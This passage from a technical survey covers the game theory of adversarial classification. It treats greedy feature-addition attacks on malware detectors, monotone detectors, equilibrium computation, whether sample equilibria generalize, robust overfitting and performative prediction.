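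$$g(A_k)\ \ge\ \Big(1-\big(1-\tfrac1k\big)^k\Big)\,g(O)\ \ge\ \Big(1-\frac1e\Big)\,g(O)\ \approx\ 0.63\,g(O).$$

For a linear score, the features contribute independently, so greedy selection finds the set that changes the score most. In a network, a single unit can break submodularity. Suppose the gain is $\max(0,a+b-1)+0.1c$ and the evader may add two features. Neither a nor b helps alone, so the greedy method starts with c and ends with a gain of 0.1, while adding a and b would give 1.

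Even where the guarantee holds, the evader may miss up to 37% of the possible gain, which weakens the convergence guarantee of Jin and colleagues.

### Monotone classifiers

A learner can avoid the search by using a monotone detector, whose score never falls when a program gains a feature. An evader who can only add features then gains nothing by adding them, so the robust loss equals the ordinary loss on unaltered programs. A network with increasing activation functions is monotone if all its weights, apart from the biases, are non-negative.

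If the learner may use any classifier, this restriction cannot raise the lowest possible robust loss. Let $s(x)$ be any detector's score, with higher values indicating malware, and define

$$\bar s(x)=\min_{x'\in S(x)} s(x').$$

Adding a feature to $x$ shrinks the set $S(x)$, so the minimum score over that set cannot fall and $\bar s$ is monotone. On malware, $\bar s(x)$ is the lowest score an attack could achieve against the original detector, so the worst-case loss is the same. On harmless programs, $\bar s(x)$ is at most $s(x)$, so the loss cannot rise. The new detector is therefore at least as good as the original against this evader.

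For a linear detector, the construction amounts to setting each negative weight to zero and adding that weight to the constant term. For a network, computing $\bar s$ may require solving the evader's problem for every input, and a monotone network of the same size may not be able to represent it. The argument also requires that the evader can always add more features to an edited program, so it fails if the total number of additions is limited.

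Monotonicity can reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. Suppose 6 of 10 harmless programs have a certain feature, but only 2 of 10 malicious ones do. A detector that flags programs without the feature makes 6 errors on these 20 programs. A monotone detector cannot treat the feature's absence as a warning, so it does best by giving every program the same label, which makes 10 errors. If the evader adds the feature to all the malware, the first detector makes 14 errors, while the monotone one still makes 10.

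The constant detector is also part of a pure Nash equilibrium. If the evader adds the feature to 4 of the 8 malicious programs that lack it, the feature becomes equally common in both classes, so the learner gains nothing by using it. As in the linear game of Balcan and colleagues, the equilibrium depends on the evader making moves that gain it nothing.

Side effects that only add features do not harm a monotone detector, but removing features can lower its score. For example, an evader may be able to replace feature a with an equivalent feature b that has less weight. The learner could merge the two into one feature, "a or b", but it would have to know that they are interchangeable, and it would lose any information in the difference between them.

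### Computing equilibria over finite sets

If the learner chooses among finitely many trained networks $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$, it can compute its best mixture by linear programming. Rathbun and colleagues do this for their table of defences and attacks, and the dual of their program gives the evader's probabilities. To let the evader choose a separate edit for each program instead of one attack method for all, the learner can solve

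$$\min_{p,\,t}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad t_i\ \ge\ \sum_{k=1}^K p_k\,L(\theta_k,\bar x,y_i)\ \text{ for every }\bar x\in S(x_i).$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of network $k$, and $t_i$ is the mixture's loss on the worst edit of program $i$. The optimization problem needs one constraint for each edit of each program, so it doesn't have to list the combinations of edits across programs. But 1,000 programs with 20 optional features each still produce about a billion constraints.

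#### Double-oracle methods

The learner can avoid listing all the constraints by adding edits only when they matter. Double-oracle methods do this for both players:

1. Start with a short list of strategies for each player.
2. Find a mixed equilibrium of the game restricted to those lists.
3. Find each player's best response to the other's mixture among all its strategies.
4. Add any response that improves on the restricted equilibrium and return to step 2. If there is none, stop.

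The final pair of strategies is an equilibrium of the full game because neither player has a better response in that game. The method must stop in a finite game because every round adds at least one new strategy.

For example, an extended version of the two-feature game adds 100 features, each naturally absent from 60% of malicious programs. The learner checks one feature and the evader removes one. Initially, the learner checks feature a and the evader removes it.

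| Round | Learner's list | Evader's list | Escape rate in restricted game | Strategy to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | a | a | 1 | Learner checks b |
| **2** | a, b | a | 0 | Evader removes b |
| **3** | a, b | a, b | 1/2 | None |

In round 3 each player uses a and b with equal probability. Checking one of the other features would let at least 60% of programs escape, so the method stops without adding any of them.

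The learner's best response to the evader's mixture also gives a lower bound on the value of the full game, and the evader's best response to the learner's mixture gives an upper bound. For networks, however, step 3 requires the learner to train a globally optimal network and the evader to solve a problem that can be NP-hard. With approximate responses, the method may stop too early and the bounds may be wrong. The learner also has infinitely many possible networks, so the argument that the method must stop no longer applies.

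#### A game solved by thresholds

Some discrete games have enough structure to make a large search unnecessary. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) studies an evader who chooses from a finite list of feature vectors. Each vector $v$ earns the evader a reward $R(v)$ even if the learner detects it, for example because a malicious app makes money before the store removes it. If the learner detects the evader, the evader loses a fixed amount and the learner gains it. The learner loses $R(v)$ in either case and is also penalized for false alarms on harmless users, who do not respond to the classifier.

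The learner may label $N$ vectors in any of $2^N$ ways. Dritsoula and colleagues show that at equilibrium it needs only threshold classifiers, which flag every vector whose reward to the evader exceeds some level, and that there are at most $N+1$ of these. The game is general-sum, but the learner's false-alarm penalties don't depend on the evader's choice, so adding them to the evader's payoff leaves the evader's best responses unchanged and turns the game into an equivalent zero-sum one.

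Suppose one fifth of users are attackers, detection is worth 4 and a false alarm costs 2. With three possible vectors, the equilibrium is as follows:

| Reward | Share of harmless users | Share of attackers | Probability of being flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| **2** | 30% | 60% | 25% |
| **3** | 10% | 20% | 50% |

Every vector gives the evader an expected payoff of 1, so the evader has no reason to switch. For the two vectors that the learner sometimes flags, the expected gain from catching attackers equals the expected loss from false alarms. The evader must therefore use these two vectors in proportion to their frequency among harmless users, which Dritsoula and colleagues describe as mimicking normal behaviour on the highest-reward part of the list. The learner can achieve the required flagging probabilities by flagging vectors with a reward of 2 or more a quarter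 of the time, only the vector with a reward of 3 another quarter, and nothing the remaining half.

The threshold game differs from the setting studied by Vorobeychik and Li, who compared using one of two given classifiers with choosing between them at random with equal probability. In the threshold game, the evader's rewards determine both the classifiers and their probabilities.

The solution works only if those rewards don't depend on the program the evader starts with. But a malware author must start with a particular program, and an edit that is easy for one program may be impossible for another. The learner must also be able to list the vectors or group them by reward, and 22,761 yes/no features allow far too many vectors to list individually.

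## Whether equilibria found on training samples hold for new data

Suppose a learner has solved its game on a sample of 10,000 programs, and the detector is then used on other programs from the same source. The detector's robust loss may be about the same on the new programs, as may the value of the game, which is the lowest loss the learner can guarantee. The pair of strategies may also still be an equilibrium, so that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Some of these properties may hold when others do not.

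In the game with two interchangeable features, for example, $t=0$ was a pure equilibrium when the sample contained two identical copies of the malicious program, because the evader could give one copy feature a and the other feature b. For new programs, however, the evader needs a rule that assigns an edit to each program, and a deterministic rule gives identical programs the same edit. The learner would then gain by moving $t$ away from zero, so the pure equilibrium no longer exists, although the robust loss at $t=0$ and the value are both still 0.69 for a stream of such programs.

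### The basic transfer result

Let $a$ be the evader's rule, which gives an input $x$ with label $y$ the alteration $a(x,y)$. Write $\hat f(\theta,a)$ for the average loss on the sample and $f(\theta,a)$ for the expected loss on the whole distribution. Suppose that for every $\theta$ and every rule $a$,

$$|f(\theta,a)-\hat f(\theta,a)|\le\eta.$$

Let $(\hat\theta,\hat a)$ be an approximate equilibrium on the sample, from which neither player can gain more than $\alpha$. For any other choice $\theta$ by the learner,

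$$f(\hat\theta,\hat a)\le\hat f(\hat\theta,\hat a)+\eta\le\hat f(\theta,\hat a)+\alpha+\eta\le f(\theta,\hat a)+\alpha+2\eta.$$

The same steps with the signs reversed work for the evader, so the pair is an approximate equilibrium on the distribution, with tolerance $\alpha+2\eta$. The error $\eta$ counts twice because the sample may make the current strategy look better than it is and the alternative look worse. The robust loss of each classifier and the value of the game differ by at most $\eta$ between the sample and the distribution.

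*Regression Equilibrium* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2019) applies this argument to a game between rival predictors, such as websites that estimate apartment prices. Each user accepts any estimate within some distance of the true price and pays one unit of money to a site with an acceptable estimate, choosing at random if there are several. The sites know only a sample of users. The paper proves that the game on the sample always has a pure equilibrium, which the sites approach if they keep switching to clearly better predictors. If the sample is large enough, the result is also an approximate equilibrium for all users.

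Their bound on the sample size is finite when each site's set of predictors has a finite pseudo-dimension, a measure of how flexibly the predictors can fit data. For two sites that each fit a straight line, the bound requires about 30 million users to guarantee, with 95% probability, that neither site can gain more than 0.1. Such bounds are usually loose, and far fewer users may be enough.

The existence result depends on the payoff. If users instead choose the most accurate site, one site's gain is the other's loss. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz give an example of this game with two linear predictors, in which one site can always gain at least nearly 1/6 by changing its predictor. More data would not help, because the game on the full distribution has no pure equilibrium.

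### An attack on the sample is not yet a strategy

The transfer result requires sample payoffs to be accurate for every pair of strategies. This condition fails in adversarial training because the evader may choose any alteration for each training input. Suppose a detector misses 10% of malicious programs as written and 60% after the best edits. A rule that makes the best edits to the training programs and leaves all others alone has a payoff of about 0.6 on the sample but only 0.1 on new programs. Such a rule exists for every sample, however large, so $\eta$ is at least about 0.5.

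Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz found the same problem with rival predictors. In their example, half the users have label 0 and half have label 1. Two of the three players can only predict 0 for everyone or 1 for everyone. The third can use a predictor that gives 0 for every user in the sample and the correct label for everyone else. If more than half the sample has label 1, the two simple players do best on the sample by predicting 1. On the whole population, each of them earns 1/6 but could earn 1/4 by switching to 0.

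Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz present this example as a sample equilibrium that does not generalize. Strictly, the third player does not play a best response on the sample, so the example shows that the other two players' best responses do not carry over to new data. This happens because the third player's set of predictors has infinite pseudo-dimension. The set of all possible attack rules also has infinite pseudo-dimension.

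#### Extending the attack to new inputs

We could try to repair the equilibrium by choosing a sensible rule for new inputs. The single-feature game shows why this is delicate. The feature's mean was 0.1 on positive inputs and −0.1 on negative ones, and the evader could change it by up to 0.3. Suppose the inputs now vary between −0.5 and 0.5, and the means in the sample happen to be 0.12 and −0.12. At the sample equilibrium, the evader moves every input by 0.12 towards the other class, and the learner gives the feature zero weight. For new data, the evader could use any of these rules:

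| Rule for new inputs | Mean on positive inputs | Learner's best weight | Learner's gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Move by 0.12** | −0.02 | −0.1 | 0.001 |
| **Leave unchanged** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| **Move by 0.3** | −0.2 | −1 | 0.1 |

Because the feature has zero weight, all three rules are best responses for the evader, and the learner's robust loss is 1 under each. Only the first rule comes close to an equilibrium, however. Recomputing the worst attack on each new input is therefore not enough, because the evader must also break ties so that the learner has no reason to change.

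#### Why the Stackelberg value avoids the problem

The robust loss on the distribution, $\rho(\theta)$, averages the loss under the worst alteration of each new input, so it does not depend on the training attacks. Since each input contributes a single number for fixed $\theta$, the sample version $\hat\rho(\theta)$ only has to be accurate for every $\theta$, not for every attack rule. If it is accurate to within $\eta$ for every $\theta$, a learner who comes within $\alpha$ of the lowest sample loss comes within $\alpha+2\eta$ of the lowest true loss.

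This also saves half of a mixed equilibrium. Let $\hat\mu$ be a mixture whose robust loss is within $\alpha$ of the minimum on the sample, and suppose the sample estimates the robust loss of every mixture to within $\eta$. By the theorem of Meunier and colleagues, the game on the full distribution has an optimal attack distribution $Q^*$. Writing $V$ for the value of that game and $f(\hat\mu,Q^*)$ for the expected loss,

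$$V\le f(\hat\mu,Q^*)\le\rho(\hat\mu)\le V+\alpha+2\eta.$$

So $\hat\mu$ and $Q^*$ form an approximate equilibrium on the data distribution. The learner can use the mixture it trained, but the evader's strategy $Q^*$ is a new attack distribution that is not given by the training sample.

The algorithms of Meunier and colleagues solve the sample game, in which the evader has a separate attack distribution for each training input. One algorithm estimates these distributions from $m$ random alterations per input. The error bound for this step shrinks as $m$ grows, but it covers only the training inputs.

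These arguments rely on a zero-sum payoff. In general-sum games, a small error in the evader's estimated costs can change its best response and make the learner's loss jump, as happened when the learner checked feature a with probability 0.59.

### How much data the robust loss needs

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, bound the error for all classifiers in a class at once. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-p$ every classifier satisfies

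$$\rho(\theta)\le\hat\rho(\theta)+2R+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/p)}{2n}}.$$

Here $R$ is the Rademacher complexity of the robust losses. To calculate it, we assign a random sign to each training example and find the classifier whose losses correlate best with these signs. $R$ is the average of this best correlation over random choices of signs, so it is high if the class of classifiers can fit random noise. With 50,000 examples and $p=0.05$, the last term is only 0.018, so whether the bound is useful depends on $R$.

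For linear classifiers, Yin and colleagues prove that $R$ is at least as large under attack as without one. It also grows with the number of coordinates $d$ unless the learner limits the sum of the absolute weights. An evader who may change each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$ can shift the score by up to $\varepsilon$ times this sum. If the learner limits only the Euclidean length of the weights to 1, the sum can reach $\sqrt d$, so for a CIFAR10 image, with $d=3072$ and $\varepsilon=8/255$, the evader could shift the score by up to 1.74. Limiting the sum itself to 1 would reduce the maximum shift to 0.03.

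Yin and colleagues also find a dependence on dimension for neural networks. In their experiments, the gap between training and test robustness grew with the dimension and shrank when they penalized the sum of absolute weights, which supports the theory. But a large $R$ shows only that some classifier in the class may perform much better on the sample than on new data. The classifier that training finds could still generalize well.

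#### A lower bound for every algorithm

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that robust learning unavoidably needs more data in some problems. In the problem it studies, inputs have $d$ coordinates and follow one of two Gaussian distributions, centred at $\theta^*$ for positive inputs and $-\theta^*$ for negative ones. The vector $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt d$, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of about $d^{1/4}$. One training example is enough to learn a linear classifier with at most 1% error on unaltered inputs. Unless $\varepsilon$ is very small, the learner needs on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples to reach at most 1% robust error.

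A rough calculation explains the difference. Suppose the learner reverses the sign of the negative examples and uses the average of all $n$ examples as its weights. A new positive input then scores about $d$ on average. Each weight contains noise of about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$. Without an evader, the noise in different coordinates mostly cancels out, but an evader can exploit the noise in all $d$ weights at once, which lowers the score by about $\varepsilon d^{5/4}/\sqrt n$. This reduction is small compared with $d$ only if $n$ is well above $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

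Schmidt and colleagues prove that with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to 1/2, about the same as always giving the same answer. Their proof uses only one perturbation per class, which the evader doesn't need to adapt to the classifier, so hiding the classifier would not remove the need for more data.

Schmidt and colleagues' second model shows how much the distribution matters. Each feature is 1 or −1 and matches the pattern for the example's class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to resist attacks. But if the learner first rounds each feature to 1 or −1, small changes disappear and one example is again enough. They suggest that this is why robustness is easier to learn on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. Rounding doesn't help against an evader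 who edits programs, because adding a feature flips its value rather than changing it slightly.

### When no single classifier can be learned

Sometimes a class contains a robust classifier, but a learner that must choose from the class cannot find one with any amount of data. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves this for a class with VC dimension 1. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension guarantees that the learner can succeed with enough data.

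Their construction begins with $m$ positive inputs whose perturbation sets don't overlap. For every subset of these inputs, the class contains one classifier with a weak spot near each input in the subset. It labels these spots negative and everything else positive. No two classifiers share a weak spot, so the VC dimension is at most 1. But the evader can fool each classifier on a different subset of the inputs, so the robust losses can take all $2^m$ patterns. A learner who has seen only some of the inputs can avoid classifiers with weak spots near those, but cannot tell which classifiers have weak spots near the others. Montasser and colleagues extend this construction to a single class that defeats every proper learner, meaning one that must output a classifier from the class.

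An improper learner may output a classifier outside the given class, such as a majority vote of several classifiers in it. In the basic construction, a majority vote of any three different classifiers is always right, because at most one of them is wrong on any altered input. Montasser and colleagues prove that every class with finite VC dimension has a robust improper learner, although the number of examples it needs may grow exponentially with that dimension.

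Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reduces this to linear growth with a much simpler method:

1. Draw many random samples, with replacement, from the training data.
2. On each one, find a classifier in the class with the lowest possible robust error.
3. Classify new inputs by a majority vote of these classifiers.

If some classifier in the class has zero robust loss, the vote's robust error is at most of order $d_{VC}/n$ plus a small term for the chance of an unlucky sample, where $d_{VC}$ is the VC dimension.

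The proof treats the classifier trained on a random sample as a randomized strategy. An evader who sees the classifier can often fool it, and the average robust error of the separate classifiers need not fall to zero. But an evader who faces the randomized strategy must use the same alteration against all the classifiers, and Montasser shows that, on average over new inputs, even the best alteration fools only a small fraction of them. The gap $G$ measures this advantage of mixing. As with the earlier votes over random draws, removing the randomness at most doubles the error bound.

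In the worst case, the number of members in the vote must grow exponentially with the VC dimension, and with fewer the learner can fail however much data it has. Linear classifiers and some simple networks need far fewer members. Image networks pose two further obstacles: PGD training does not reliably find the lowest robust error, and the VC dimension usually exceeds the number of training images, which makes the bound useless.

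Mianjy and Arora's guarantee for linearly separable data does not depend on the VC dimension. Their training algorithm draws a new example at every step, so it has no fixed sample to overfit. The 1.3 million steps in the earlier example therefore require 1.3 million examples. The theorem does not cover the usual practice of training on the same images hundreds of times.

### Stability and the choice of measure

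Unlike the bounds on classes of classifiers, stability bounds take into account how the learner finds its classifier. A training algorithm is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the resulting classifier's loss on any input. Classifiers trained by a stable algorithm have similar average losses on training data and new data.

*Train simultaneously, generalize better* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2021) applies this idea to minimax games. It shows that in convex-concave games GDA need not generalize well, while the proximal point method, which takes more cautious steps, has a generalization guarantee. For non-convex games, the paper's bounds favour GDA with similar step sizes for both players over an algorithm that fully solves the evader's problem in every round. Convergence theory, by contrast, favours a fast or exact evader, so the training method that best solves the sample game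 may not generalize best.

Ozdaglar and colleagues (2022) argue in *What is a Good Metric to Study Generalization of Minimax Learners?* that comparing robust losses on old and new data can be misleading. They propose using the primal gap, which is the robust loss minus its lowest possible value. For example, suppose the payoff is $\theta^2+\delta z$, where $z$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the evader picks one $\delta$ between −100 and 100 for all examples. The true robust loss is $\theta^2$, because $z$ averages to zero. In a sample of 10,000, the average of $z$ is typically about 0.008 away from zero, which makes the sample's robust loss about 0.8 higher than the true one. But the learner still picks $\theta=0$ on the sample, which also minimizes the true robust loss, so the primal gap is zero.

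Both papers study an evader who makes one choice for the whole data set, such as the weights of an attack network. This fits GANs better than standard adversarial training, where the evader attacks each image separately. An evader limited to attack networks of fixed size can also use its network on new inputs, so the transfer result can apply with a small $\eta$. However, the equilibrium then protects the learner only against attacks that such a network can produce.

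### Robust overfitting

Experiments on images show that the gap between training and test error can be large. Schmidt and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both report that adversarially trained networks reached only 47% accuracy on attacked CIFAR10 test images. Yin and colleagues report about 96% accuracy on attacked training images, so the error rates differed by about 0.49. With $\eta=0.49$, the transfer result would allow a player to gain 0.98 at a supposed equilibrium, which is almost no guarantee. On MNIST, Schmidt and colleagues found only a small gap.

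*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that, as training continued, accuracy under attack on test images first rose and then fell, while the network kept improving on the training images. This happened on four image datasets and with two kinds of perturbation limit. Stopping training at the best point was enough to match the gains reported for most newer training methods.

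*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* explains robust overfitting as a change in the relative strength of the players. Learners usually cut the step size (the learning rate) late in training. In the paper's CIFAR10 experiments, robust overfitting did not appear when the step size stayed constant, but began immediately after a cut, whenever the cut came. The paper proposes that a learner with smaller steps can memorize the particular attacks on its training images. The network later correctly classified fewer than 25% of the attacked images that had fooled it at epoch 60 when the step size stayed constant, but most of them after a cut.

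Memorizing an attack can create a new weakness. Suppose the evader adds a faint pattern typical of dogs to a training image of a cat, and the network classifies it as a dog. If the network then memorizes that this pattern means "cat", the evader can later use the same pattern to make the network classify a dog as a cat. This explanation predicts that classes confused in one direction during training will later be confused in the opposite direction on test images. The correlation between the two kinds of confusion rose after the step size was cut, and was almost absent without a cut.

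The paper's method, ReBAT, cuts the step size less and keeps the network's predictions close to those of an average of its past versions. ReBAT++ also strengthens the training attack after the cut. The table gives results for an 18-layer network after 200 epochs. "Best" is the network with the highest accuracy under PGD on a validation set.

| Method | Clean accuracy, final | Under AutoAttack, best | Under AutoAttack, final |
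|---|---|---|---|
| **PGD training** | 84.7% | 47.5% | 42.3% |
| **ReBAT** | 81.9% | 51.1% | 51.2% |
| **ReBAT++** | 78.9% | 51.5% | 51.4% |

The experiments with different step sizes are good evidence that cutting the step size triggers overfitting in this setting. They are weaker evidence for the false-pattern explanation, because ReBAT restricts the learner in ways that could reduce other kinds of memorization too. ReBAT still trains and attacks with cross-entropy, the surrogate loss that Robey and colleagues claim causes robust overfitting, yet its accuracy under attack hardly falls. Replacing the evader's surrogate is therefore not the only way to reduce robust overfitting.

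In this account, "balance" means a period of constant robustness, which need not be a Nash equilibrium. After the cut, the learner gets closer to minimizing the robust loss on the sample, but its robust loss on new images rises, so a better solution to the sample game can be a worse classifier.

### Small samples and additional data

With little data, adversarial training can even give lower robust accuracy than ordinary training. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) proves this for a high-dimensional linear problem without label noise. The paper also reports the same effect on standard image datasets with visible attacks that remove information about the class, such as masking part of the image. Adversarial training helped once there was enough data.

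Additional data can help even without labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon and colleagues (2019) used an ordinary classifier to label new inputs, then trained a robust classifier on them. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, this method needs no more labelled examples than ordinary learning. On CIFAR10, they added 500,000 unlabelled images and beat the previous best accuracy under attack by more than five percentage points.

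Later work replaced collected images with generated ones. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR10 using synthetic data. They also used larger networks and much more computation than the work in the table, so data alone does not explain the improvement. They predict that accuracy will level off at about 90% with further scaling. In a small test, people's accuracy also levelled off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer clearly showed their original class. The remaining errors would then come from a perturbation set that is too large, and more data could not fix them.

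### When the data respond to the classifier

All these bounds assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the sample, before the evader alters them. But releasing a detector can change which programs people write. Suppose 90% of malware belongs to family A and 10% to family B, and a detector has a robust error of 0.1 on A and 0.6 on B. Its overall robust error is 0.15. If malware authors respond by writing 80% of their programs in family B, the error rises to 0.5, although even an infinitely large sample from before the release would have given an estimate of 0.15.

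If the loss lies between 0 and 1, such a shift can change the robust loss by at most the fraction of the distribution that moves, which is 0.7 here. This can extend the bounds, but the learner would need to know the size of the shift before releasing the detector. A different detector with an error of 0.3 on both families would look worse on the sample, but a shift between them would not affect it.

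*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies distributions $D(\theta)$ that depend on the deployed model. A model is performatively stable if it is optimal for the data that its own deployment produces, so the learner has no reason to retrain. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce. Stability resembles a Nash equilibrium because the learner takes the current distribution as fixed, while optimality resembles a Stackelberg equilibrium because the learner anticipates the response. A sample collected under one model can be used to test whether that model is stable, but to find the optimal model, the learner also needs to know how the distribution would change under models it has never deployed.

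The perturbation set can change too, and a larger sample of old programs cannot reveal which edits evaders will discover next.
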